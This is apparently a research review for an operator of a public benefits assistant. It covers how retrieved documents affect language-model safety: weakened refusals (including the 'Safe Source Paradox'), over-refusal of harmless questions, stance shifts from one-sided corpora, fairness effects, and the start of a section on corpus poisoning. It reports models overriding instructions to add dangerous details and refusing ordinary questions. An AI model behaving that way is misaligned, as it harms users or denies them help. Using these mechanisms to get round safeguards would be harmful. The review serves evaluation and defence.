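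Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but An and colleagues attribute its low rate to poor reading. When they gave the models 445 harmless questions with paragraphs that contained the answers, Gemma refused 22.2%, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. An operator who replaced such a model with a more capable one might lose the apparent safety.

The researchers read a sample of unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning an account of how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding the police. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, although the prompt had told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training, which consists mostly of questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

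The 9.2% figure doesn't apply directly to a benefits office, because the sixteen categories of harm include unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice, and explaining the law on housing support is the county assistant's job. The comparison between conditions is more useful to the county than the absolute rates. Results from testing the model without documents may not apply either. Attack prompts that the researchers had optimised against Llama-3-8B without documents mostly failed once documents were present, while plain harmful questions succeeded more often.

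### Assistants that search for themselves

In those experiments, software fetched documents for every question. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested agents, assistants that decide when to search and what to search for. They used GPT-4o-mini and four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights. On 200 unsafe prompts, access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate from 96% to 68% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 96% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' rates fell by amounts between those two.

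Refusals sometimes fell with little increase in harm. With web search, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on the same prompts fell from 98% to 88%, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5. Some of the answers that replaced refusals were presumably harmless. The drop in safety was much more serious on a harder set of 250 harmful web tasks, where Qwen's score fell from 4.82 to 3.78 with Wikipedia access.

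The researchers also report fewer refusals on questions about social groups, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. Those results are harder to interpret because employment statistics can answer that question. An assistant that finds them and answers has not clearly got worse.

Yu and colleagues found that a single retrieved document produced most of the decline in safety in Llama-3.2-3B, and that adding more made little further difference. More accurate searching did not make the model less safe. They conclude that the decline is largely independent of what the documents contain. But their agents' instructions also changed when search was switched on, and they never gave the agents irrelevant documents, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of being told to search and answer.

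### Separating the answer from the topic

Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied the missing comparison in September 2026. To build their benchmark, they took Wikipedia articles that contain usable harmful information and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions that a particular passage answers. This produced 987 questions, but 304 of them concerned explosives, so the published results use a more balanced set of 346 covering 20 kinds of harm, from fraud to self-harm.

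Each model answered every question four times: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with on-topic documents that left it out, and with random harmless ones.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then checked each answer against the expected one. Its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts on 95% to 96% of a sample of 100. The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered accurately.

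| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure how often the user received the requested information, not how often the model refused. Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 6.4% to 41.3% reflects fewer refusals, but it may also reflect documents supplying information the model lacked. The combined figure still matters for assessing misuse, because the user gets the information either way.

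The researchers measured harmfulness separately, counting an answer as unsafe if at least two of their three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer and least often with random documents. With on-topic documents, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were roughly at or below their original levels. Phi's rate stayed slightly above its original level, which was very low, and Qwen's stayed clearly above.

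Qwen's results show why accuracy and harmfulness should be measured separately. On-topic documents raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points but made its answers noticeably more harmful. In one example, Qwen's answer stated that the documents did not contain what the user wanted, then listed dangerous steps that did not come from the documents. With random documents, the answer ended before the dangerous steps. Checking only whether the answer matched the reference would have missed some of this harm. The classifiers had the opposite weakness of passing some accurate answers that the researchers thought should have been flagged, particularly about historical events and non-violent crimes, and some where the model had added a note that the material was for educational purposes.

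The low rates with random documents are partly accidental, because in many of those refusals the assistant said it lacked information and did not mention that the request was dangerous.

The researchers expected that models better at using harmless documents would also give away more harmful information. They found the reverse, a correlation of −0.70. But with only five models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

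### Pages that warn against the behaviour

The charity's library probably contains warnings about benefit fraud, and those pages may make the county's assistant less careful. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports evidence of this effect in several models.

The AgentREVEAL framework uses HarmURLBench, a collection that pairs 320 harmful requests from a standard test set with 1,405 real web pages. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the request and for its stance. A stance of 1 means the page opposes the behaviour or refuses to help with it, and 5 means it directly provides what the user wants. The main tests used only pages with a relevance of at least 3. The researchers gave eight open-weight models a tool for fetching the page and told them to base their answers on it. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full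 compliance.

| Model | No page | Relevant page, opposing | Relevant page, enabling | Irrelevant page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.64 | 3.62 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.65 | 3.27 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | 2.93 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.81 | 1.36 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | 3.03 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 1.78 |
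| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.86 | 1.20 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 1.72 |

Nawal and colleagues call the increase with opposing pages the "Safe Source Paradox" and report it as 25%. This figure is the rise in the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, not a 25% increase in successful requests. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, but not in the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. The four models from the Qwen2.5 family had an average increase of about 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four, so the 25% figure depends on which models were tested.

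The last column helps explain the cause. For that condition, the researchers paired requests with pages on unrelated subjects, namely cash-machine malware, an illegal drug and a software vulnerability. Some of those pages gave direct instructions for wrongdoing, yet the average score was slightly below the score with no page. Harmful text did not generally loosen the models' refusals when it was unrelated to the request.

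The researchers also looked at where the harmful details came from, using two of the Qwen models. When an opposing page had made an answer more harmful, 88% to 90% of the answer's three-word sequences did not occur on the page. The researchers also removed each model's tendency to refuse and had it write about the same subject without any page. The harmful answers usually shared more words with this text than with the page, which suggests that the page prompted the model to use knowledge it already had.

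A further experiment measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with a refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 0.83 with no page and 0.18 with the opposing page. When GPT-4o replaced the words specific to the harmful subject but kept the warnings, the probability rose to 0.65. The researchers had chosen requests for which the page was known to weaken refusals, so the initial drop overstates the typical effect. The recovery is better evidence because it shows that the page's subject matter had more effect than its tone.

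### Fetching before asking

Nawal and colleagues also kept the page fixed and varied how it reached the model. The average harmfulness score was 2.47 when they pasted the text into the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched the same text with a tool after seeing the harmful request. Without a page, the score was 1.80, so the content accounts for most of the increase and fetching it with a tool adds a little.

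In their alternative design, DEFER, the user asks the model only to fetch the page in the first turn, then makes the harmful request in the second. This lowered the average to 2.44. The researchers propose that a model becomes less likely to refuse once it has acted on a harmful request by fetching something, which they call commitment bias.

They summarise the increase over the no-page score as a sum:

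$$\Delta H=\alpha+\beta B+\gamma \tilde{s}$$

Here α is the effect of a relevant page, β is the effect of timing, and γ is the effect of stance. *B* is 1 if the model fetches the page after seeing the request and 0 if the page and request are separate. The stance term runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for an enabling one. The averages give β = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22 and γ = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. An opposing page fetched in the same turn raised the score by 0.45, and subtracting β leaves about 0.23 for α. By this rough estimate, relevance and timing contribute about equally to the effect of a warning page, and moving from a warning to instructions adds more than either.

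DEFER adds a turn to the conversation, which might itself have given the model another chance to refuse. To check, the researchers put a harmless exchange before the ordinary combined request. The score fell by only 0.10, about a third of the fall that DEFER produced in the same six models, so the separation itself is the likelier cause of most of the benefit. DEFER did not reduce usefulness in a small test with 94 factual questions per model, where accuracy rose from 69% to 85%.

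However, DEFER requires someone to know which page to fetch before the model sees the question. That works for a link or an attachment, but the county's retriever uses the resident's question to choose the passages. Separating the steps there would require a different design, and the experiment doesn't show how well one would work.

An agent that refuses a harmful request before searching avoids the problem. When Nawal and colleagues let models choose whether to retrieve documents for harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B searched 85.1% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7% and OpenAI's o4-mini 1.4%. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that harmful answers from two small search agents were consistently associated with unsafe search queries. Agents retrained with rewards for both safe queries and safe answers gave over 90% fewer harmful answers than agents trained only to be useful.

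### Which explanations the controls rule out

These studies seem to disagree about whether harmless documents weaken refusals. An et al. and Nawal et al. find that they often do, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser find a clear effect in only one of five models.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Both 2026 studies tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both studies, on-topic text that did not contain the answer clearly raised harmfulness in Qwen, while Gemma and Llama showed either no change or one too small to be reliable. However, in the tests with a fetching tool, pages that discussed the subject without opposing the behaviour raised Gemma's and Llama's scores by about 0.4 points. Llama's scores in those tests are doubtful because 47% of its outputs were further tool calls instead of written answers.

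The kind of request probably matters too. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ask for particular facts and leave out requests to write harmful content. An on-topic document can't make a model reveal a fact it doesn't know. The other test sets include requests to write something, such as misinformation, which a model can do from general knowledge once it stops refusing.

Context length is the easiest explanation to reject. Random documents lengthen the prompt but produced the fewest harmful answers, and unrelated pages of similar length restored most of the Qwen models' tendency to refuse. An and colleagues found that more documents led to more unsafe answers, but each additional document was relevant to the question, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of length. All of these tests used a single page or a handful of passages, and models may respond differently to prompts with hundreds.

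An instruction to answer from the documents isn't enough to cause the effect either. An and colleagues found nearly the same rate of unsafe answers whether they told models to use only the documents or to use their own knowledge as well. In the fetching tests, harmfulness returned to about its original level when the page was irrelevant, even though the instruction to rely on the page stayed in place. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows that such an instruction can even make a model more reluctant to answer. A model that was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer without documents. The instruction may still matter when combined with relevant text. Testing that would require giving a model on-topic documents without telling it to use them, which neither An and colleagues nor Nawal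 and colleagues did.

Pasted text also weakened refusals, so the tool step is not necessary for the effect. The tool step had little effect when the page was irrelevant, but it added to the effect of relevant text in most of the models tested. The result for irrelevant pages also counts against the view of Yu and colleagues that the content hardly matters. Their more and less accurate searches probably both returned text about the subject of the request, which would explain why accuracy made so little difference.

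The remaining factors are the harmful answer itself and the topic. Documents that contain the answer have the largest and most consistent effect, which appeared in every model in the benchmark. Text on the same topic without the answer has a smaller effect that varies widely between models. Its relevant words may bring out knowledge the model would otherwise withhold. The Qwen experiments support this explanation, but no one has run them on the other models. The form of the text may also matter. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined agents that retrieve records of their own past tasks, and found that harmless records written as actions to carry out could override the agents' caution in sensitive situations. A partner's how-to guides might have a similar effect, but the study did not test outside documents.

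Screening the charity's library for dangerous pages is therefore worthwhile for the county, but not enough. When Nawal and colleagues ran a safety classifier on their pages, it flagged only 18.8% of the opposing ones. That is reasonable, since most of those pages contain nothing dangerous. Splitting pages into passages doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers gave the model only the five passages that best matched the request, as many RAG systems do, the harmfulness score fell only from 2.66 to 2.62. The county has to test the library together with the model it will use.

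### When documents cause too many refusals

Retrieved text can also make an assistant refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) paired harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. Across these combinations, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

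Llama's refusals changed little when all the retrieved passages were harmless and rose steeply as the number of harmful ones grew. It refused most often on chemistry, followed by medicine and law. If the charity's library includes detailed case notes on fraud, the assistant might refuse to tell a resident what counts as a lodger because of the passages retrieved with her question, and she would have no way of knowing why.

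The researchers labelled each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect one, with no separate label for missing information. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, so they may have refused some questions because the passages lacked the information needed to answer. The share of refusals due to excessive caution could therefore be lower than 53.4%.

Maskey and colleagues also adjusted Llama's internal activity while it wrote, pushing that activity towards the patterns seen when the model answered harmless questions normally. This cut the refusal rate to 4.3%. They chose the settings using examples from the test set, so performance on new questions may be worse. An operator that rents a model through an API usually can't make this kind of change.

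Llama-3.1-8B gave far more harmful information when a document contained it, but it also refused many harmless questions when harmful passages surrounded them. A single count of refusals could therefore hide both changes.

### Newer and larger models

Larger models are usually affected less, but size alone has not removed the effect. Yu and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 3 on their 200 unsafe prompts. Access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate by 31 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 6 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. On the harder web tasks, the largest model's refusal rate still fell by 21 points, from 91% to 70%.

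In tests so far, commercial models have moved less. Nawal and colleagues gave opposing pages to six closed or very large models and again compared their scores with and without a page. GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by only 0.07 to 0.09 points, DeepSeek-V3 by 0.22, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.39 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.61. The researchers excluded copyright requests from these figures because the pages for those requests mostly discussed copyright enforcement, not the work the user wanted. On those requests, four of the six models became less compliant, by 1.75 to 3.38 points. An operator concerned mainly with copyright would therefore draw a more favourable conclusion from the same experiment.

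Separating the fetch from the request also had mixed results in this group. It reduced the share of harmful answers from 11.7% to 4.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but raised it from 23.1% to 32.7% for DeepSeek-V3. An operator can't assume the design will help without testing it on the specific model.

All of these commercial models date from 2025 or earlier. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested none of them, because sending their questions to a commercial service would have broken its terms of use. There appear to be no public tests of how ordinary retrieved documents affect refusals of harmful requests in the frontier models of 2026.

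Other evidence about recent models is only indirect. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found near-zero violation rates in leading models, especially Anthropic's Claude series, when no one was attacking them. A low starting rate is encouraging, since An and colleagues found that models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same with retrieval. But Llama-2-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at 0.3%, and with safe documents Llama-2-7B rose to 7.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.7%.

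*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on harmless questions that the available documents could not answer. The two models declined to answer only 1.4% of the time, and only 3.2% of the time when the search tool refused to return results. Some of the older models in the retrieval tests avoided harmful answers because they stopped when the documents lacked the information. Models that rarely stop for that reason would have to recognise that a request is harmful to avoid answering it. They may well do so, but an operator can find out only by testing them on harmful requests with on-topic documents that leave out the answer.

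## How one-sided documents change the positions the assistant takes

An outside corpus can also change which side an assistant takes, even if every document in it is accurate. Suppose two of the charity's articles displace the only two passages defending the shared-household rule, leaving four that criticise it and one that describes it. When a resident asks whether the rule is fair, the assistant has room for perhaps three arguments, and the passages contain only arguments against the rule. Unless it adds a defence from its own knowledge, it will give an accurate but one-sided answer.

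Lai and colleagues trace the problem to this condensing step. A short answer leaves out most of the retrieved facts, and standard RAG training doesn't penalise a model when the omitted facts come mainly from one side. Common quality checks also miss the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that an answer that accurately repeats one-sided passages will score well on faithfulness to its sources.

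### Adding accurate arguments for one side

Yang and colleagues measured the effect with their 210 contested questions on 42 topics. They made two slanted versions of a corpus of 51,898 documents, one by adding only documents that supported the proposition and the other by adding only documents that opposed it. A language model wrote the added documents from material collected by ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on public controversies. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 252 to be clearly one-sided and supported by their sources. The assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, received the five top-ranked passages for each question.

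The researchers added two, four, five or seven documents per topic. They report the size of each addition as a share of the topic's debate documents. If a topic already has *N* of these and the researchers add *n*, the share is:

$$r=\frac{n}{N+n}$$

An average topic had about 35 debate documents, so seven added documents make up 7/42, or 17%, of the new total. The mean share across the 42 topics is slightly higher, at 18.9%, because seven documents make up a larger share of a topic with little other material. The 294 documents added across all topics make up only 0.56% of the whole corpus (294/(51,898 + 294)).

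| Documents added | Share of topic's debate documents | Share of whole corpus | Stance score, supporting documents | Stance score, opposing documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6.4% | 0.16% | +0.115 | −0.129 | 0.244 |
| 168 | 11.9% | 0.32% | +0.230 | −0.197 | 0.427 |
| 210 | 14.4% | 0.40% | +0.297 | −0.234 | 0.531 |
| 294 | 18.9% | 0.56% | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |

The gap would reach its maximum of 2 if every answer opposed the proposition with one corpus and supported it with the other. A gap of 0.698 would result if about 73 of the 210 answers switched sides completely, or if about 147 moved one step, between neutral and a side.

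The largest addition made up only about one document in 178, but it supplied an average of 1.7 of the five passages in the prompt in the supporting corpus and 1.4 in the opposing one. Nearly all the other documents are about other topics, so the retriever does not select them. An operator can therefore better estimate the influence of an import by counting documents topic by topic. For example, a charity library that makes up 1% of the county's corpus might still supply most of its documents on shared households.

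The evidence is weaker at the lowest concentration. Yang and colleagues test whether each score differs from zero, and all eight do. But the assistant already scored +0.043 with no added documents, and the 95% interval for the lowest concentration of supporting documents, +0.014 to +0.215, includes that value. The answers behind the +0.043 also came from an earlier run, and the researchers have no record of its exact model version. The comparison between the two slanted corpora doesn't depend on that run, and their intervals don't overlap even at the lowest concentration.

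The researchers' prompt probably made the shifts larger. It told the model to answer directly in three to five sentences, to use only the documents, and not to refuse or call the documents insufficient. An assistant free to mention a missing side might shift less. The added documents were unusually uniform, at 45 to 82 words each, and the researchers used one retriever and only English text. Articles that people wrote for a real campaign could have a stronger or weaker effect.

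The effect occurs in more than one model. Yang and colleagues tested four other models with the largest addition, keeping the retrieved passages the same.

| Model | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
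| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |

Gemma's gap was about half the size of the others', mainly because opposing documents barely moved it. Gemma also gave more unusable answers than any other model. With the supporting documents, it refused 7 questions and a content filter blocked 11 more answers, so its score covers 192 of the 210 questions. The missing answers are too few to explain the whole difference, and the experiment doesn't show why opposing documents moved Gemma less than supporting ones.

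The number of added documents in the prompt doesn't fully explain the size of a shift either. Choosing the five passages for variety of content selected slightly fewer of the opposing documents than choosing them to balance the positions, but the answers leaned further. The balance of the whole set of passages matters, including those already in the corpus.

### Positions before and after reading a book

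Geng and colleagues tested much longer texts. The models gave their positions on 51 political proposals, such as rent control and stricter gun laws, before and after summarising up to 80,000 words of a single work. Of the 14 works, seven leaned conservative and seven progressive. Separately, the models searched the web for material about the work and summarised what they found. The researchers also tested actions, such as approving or denying an application at a border checkpoint. The table shows how often the models' answers or actions changed.

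| Model | Positions, after reading | Positions, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

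Geng and colleagues report no run in which the models answered twice without reading anything in between. They compare the changes with zero instead of with a noise floor, so readers can't tell persuasion from ordinary inconsistency using the table alone.

The research condition gives a rough upper limit on the inconsistency. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its positions after research, so if it is about equally consistent in both conditions, reading caused most of the 13.5% of changes in the reading condition. The difference between the two conditions is 16 points for Grok 4 but only 1.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B, so inconsistency could account for nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's changes. This method understates the effect of reading if research also persuaded the models.

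How often a model changed its positions depended on the book, which is further evidence that the content mattered. Inconsistency alone should produce about as many changes whichever book the model was given. Grok 4 changed 13.7% of its positions after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and 51.0% after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. Claude 4 Sonnet changed an average of 27% after the conservative works and 9% after the progressive ones. The researchers suggest that the models began closer to the progressive answers and so had more room to move toward the conservative ones.

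The same check makes some of the results for actions look doubtful. Gemini changed between 23% and 33% of its actions whichever of the 14 works it read, and nearly as many after research. That looks more like inconsistent tool use than persuasion, so Gemini's higher rate for actions than for statements isn't good evidence that reading influenced its actions more. The share of actions Grok changed did vary with the book, from 10.3% after *The Second Sex* to 70.3% after Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*.

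Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text caused the changes, using three conservative works and ten of the questions. Grok changed 90% of its positions after reading the full text, and still changed 90% when the researchers hid the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. They conclude that a work's general framing matters more than its content on a particular topic. However, Grok also changed 77% to 90% of its positions after reading only the most relevant sentences, so for this model either those sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been enough. Each figure comes from only about 30 answers, and the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the other model in this test, show no clear pattern.

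If the finding about framing also holds for shorter texts, deleting the charity's pages on the shared-household rule might not make the assistant neutral on the rule again, because pages on other subjects could carry the same outlook. Those pages would have an effect only if they reached the prompt. A retriever that supplies five passages is closer to the research condition, in which the models mostly saw excerpts and summaries, than to reading a book. The larger shifts are more relevant to assistants that load whole documents into a long prompt.

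### Giving the assistant several sides at once

An operator might try to avoid these effects by including sources from every side. Lai and colleagues tested that arrangement with PoliFrameQA, a set of 1,907 questions about American political news. Each question comes with a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article on the same issue. Any one of the three contains enough information to answer the question, so a model never has to rely on a particular side's article.

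GPT-4o-mini first answered each question using each article separately, and software split those answers into about 71,400 individual facts. About 47,000 of them appeared on more than one side. An automatic labeller marked about 5,200 of the remaining facts as informationally biased, meaning that including or stressing them could sway a reader, even though they may well be true. Finally, the researchers gave each model all three articles and recorded which facts appeared in its answer.

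All five models in the main test repeated biased facts. Biased facts made up 7.6% of the facts in Llama-2-7B's answers, the lowest proportion of the five, but the model repeated 55% of the left's biased facts, 57% of the centre's and 60% of the right's. Its proportion was low mainly because it left out so many facts. It included about 48% of the unbiased facts, compared with 59% for GPT-4o-mini.

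Whether models favour one side is less clear. The researchers excluded GPT-4o-mini from this comparison because it had written the reference answers. The other four models each repeated a larger share of the right's biased facts than of the centre's, but the differences were only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and none was statistically reliable. When the researchers regenerated the answers to 100 questions with three of the models, only one favoured the right over the centre in every run.

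The pattern also varied by model. The table shows the share of each side's biased facts that models repeated on a subset of 500 questions.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 52% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 47% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen2-7B | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 66% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 64% | 58% |
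| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 65% | 64% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so many of these differences could be chance. Still, five of the eight models repeated biased facts from the centre most often, which is the opposite of the tendency in the main test. An operator can't assume that a finding about one model's slant will apply to its successor. Larger models weren't better at filtering out biased facts. Both models in the 70-billion-parameter class repeated more biased facts from every side than the smaller models in their families did, while including about as many unbiased facts.

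Lai and colleagues then tried four ways of reducing the bias. Two added either a short request for neutrality or an explanation of left, centre and right reporting to the prompt. The other two further trained the model to prefer less biased answers. All four lowered the proportion of biased facts, but the models also left out more of the other facts. Direct preference optimisation, the strongest training method, cut the proportion for Qwen2-7B from 10.0% to 2.4%, but the share of unbiased facts that reached the answer also fell, from 54% to 21%. A resident's answer would be less slanted because it contained much less information.

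The detailed results for that method are hard to reconcile. After training, Qwen repeated more of each side's biased facts, up from about 60% to between 64% and 69%. If it repeated more biased facts in an answer with fewer facts overall, the proportion of biased facts should have risen. The loss of useful information is better supported. Explaining the three kinds of reporting to Qwen in the prompt worked best. It modestly reduced the biased facts from all three sides but still lowered the coverage of unbiased facts from 54% to 45%.

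### Effects on how the assistant treats social groups

Many operators also want their assistant not to make assumptions about people because of their age, religion or sex. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether retrieval makes two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more likely to make such assumptions. They built collections in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the examples were unfair. The models predicted students' reading scores, answered questions that invite stereotypes, and continued conversations in which a speaker mentions a social identity.

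Fairness generally got worse as the share of unfair examples rose, and a 20% share was enough to produce biased answers. In the two GPT models, fairness fell slightly for race and sexual orientation and more for religion and age. The researchers suggest that developers have concentrated on the best-known kinds of bias.

Removing biased examples about one category didn't always keep answers about that category fair. When every retrieved example about race was fair but examples about nationality or sexual orientation were biased, GPT-4o became less fair about race. Different categories affected GPT-4o-mini, and on physical appearance and social class, biased examples from other categories sometimes made answers fairer. A county that screens a library only for racial bias could therefore miss a cause of racial bias in the answers, but it can't determine from these results which other category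 to check.

Even entirely fair examples reduced fairness in many categories. Some of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is that no one can tell. With retrieval, the models chose that response less often and picked a person more often, which gave stereotypes more chance to affect the answer. Hu and colleagues think that retrieved material makes models more confident. The fair examples for this task also all came from questions with definite answers, and a model given several of them may imitate them by giving a definite answer too. Ordinary documents wouldn't necessarily have the same effect, and the study didn't compare the examples with unrelated text.

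The Llama models seemed fairer than the GPT models on the stereotype questions, but they answered fewer than half correctly, which suggests they were guessing. The smaller Llama model also declined to answer 10% of the questions even without retrieval. A separate evaluation, *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (2024), found fairness problems in both the retrieval and the writing stage, so an operator needs to check both which passages the retriever selects and how the model uses them.

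### Retrieving written rules to improve judgement

The same sensitivity to documents can improve an assistant's judgement. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, gave models short moral rules with stories that called for a moral verdict. One rule is that people should consult their partner before making major decisions that affect them both.

Ordinary retrieval has trouble finding the right rule, because a long story about a holiday booking may share few words with a general principle about consulting a partner. Han and colleagues had a language model rewrite each story and each rule as a situation and a behaviour, then compared the vectors of the rewritten versions. With one widely used embedding model, the matching rule ranked first for 35% of stories, up from 21% without the rewriting.

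On a dataset of questions about manners in different cultures, a single retrieved rule raised agreement with the dataset's verdicts from about 80% to 93–95% in all three models tested. Results on a harder set of moral dilemmas were more mixed.

| Model | No rules | One rule, matched collection | One rule, independent collection | Ten rules, independent collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.8% | 67.9% | 62.9% | 65.9% |
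| Gemma-2-9B | 63.0% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 72.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one rule for each dilemma in the matched collection, so the assistant could always be given a rule written for the case at hand. Real policy libraries rarely have one. The independent collection is a better guide to what an operator could expect, because the researchers derived its 2,000 rules from a different set of disputes. Its rules still helped the two weaker models. But compared with no rules, one rule made GPT-4o-mini less accurate, and ten raised its accuracy by only about 1 point.

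An assistant that ignored every retrieved norm would therefore avoid adopting the charity's outlook, but it also couldn't use the county's own guidance. If the county writes guidance for staff on helping a resident who is unsure whether her brother counts as a lodger, it wants the assistant to find that page and follow it. The results for GPT-4o-mini suggest that such guidance should be specific and easy to retrieve, since a loosely related rule can be worse than none. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their two-part descriptions may not capture conflicts between rules or which rule takes priority. An operator that imports a partner's policies alongside its own will often have to resolve such conflicts.

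### Whether neutrality is the right target

Yang and colleagues treat a score near zero as the goal. That suits their questions, which they chose because no single answer is widely accepted. But they warn that a score statistically indistinguishable from zero doesn't prove the answers are balanced.

Zero is a worse target when the evidence favours one side. Geng and colleagues' list of proposals includes requiring the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for schoolchildren, banning genetically modified foods, and having the government act on climate change. Each combines a question of values with questions of fact. People who agree about a vaccine's safety can still disagree about whether the state should require it. An assistant can reasonably stay neutral on the requirement, but it shouldn't be neutral on whether the vaccine is safe merely because someone has added many pages claiming that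 it isn't.

An average score can make this kind of damage look like an improvement. Suppose the county has 100 test questions. The evidence clearly supports the proposition on 40 of them, and the other 60 are matters of opinion. An assistant that supports the 40 and stays neutral on the 60 scores +0.40. If a new library makes it neutral on 30 of the 40, the score falls to +0.10, which is closer to zero even though 30 answers have become worse.

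To avoid this, the county can set a target *t<sub>i</sub>* for each question and measure the average distance between the targets and the answers' labels *v<sub>i</sub>*:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|v_i-t_i|$$

In the example, *D* rises from 0 to 0.30, which correctly shows that the library did harm. Questions that mix facts and values need to be split first, so that the county can expect a definite answer on whether a vaccine is safe and a neutral one on whether to require it.

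The drawback is that someone has to choose the targets. The county might record the fairness of its own rule as settled and then count every criticism as an error. A target of zero avoids this problem because it treats both sides alike and doesn't require the operator to decide who is right. If the county sets other targets, it should write down the evidence for each before running the test and ask someone with no stake in the policy to review them. It can't just use the position of centrist sources as the target, because Lai and colleagues found biased facts in the centre articles too.

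Comparing two slanted corpora avoids much of the argument over which answers are right. Yang and colleagues' gap of 0.698 is a problem whatever those answers are, because accurate arguments for both sides already existed and the corpora differed only in which ones someone had added. The effect of a single library is harder to judge, because the county also has to decide whether the charity's articles added relevant new evidence or only more arguments for one side.

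## What deliberate poisoning can do

The charity in the county's example means well and its articles are accurate. But someone else, such as a volunteer with a grudge or a stranger who guesses an editor's password, could add documents to its library to change the assistant's answers. Security researchers call this poisoning.

### Reaching the prompt and changing the answer

A planted document works only if the retriever selects it and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived these two conditions and compared texts that met one or both. They used 100 factual questions and a Wikipedia collection of 2.7 million passages. For each question they planted five texts, and the retriever passed five passages to the model.

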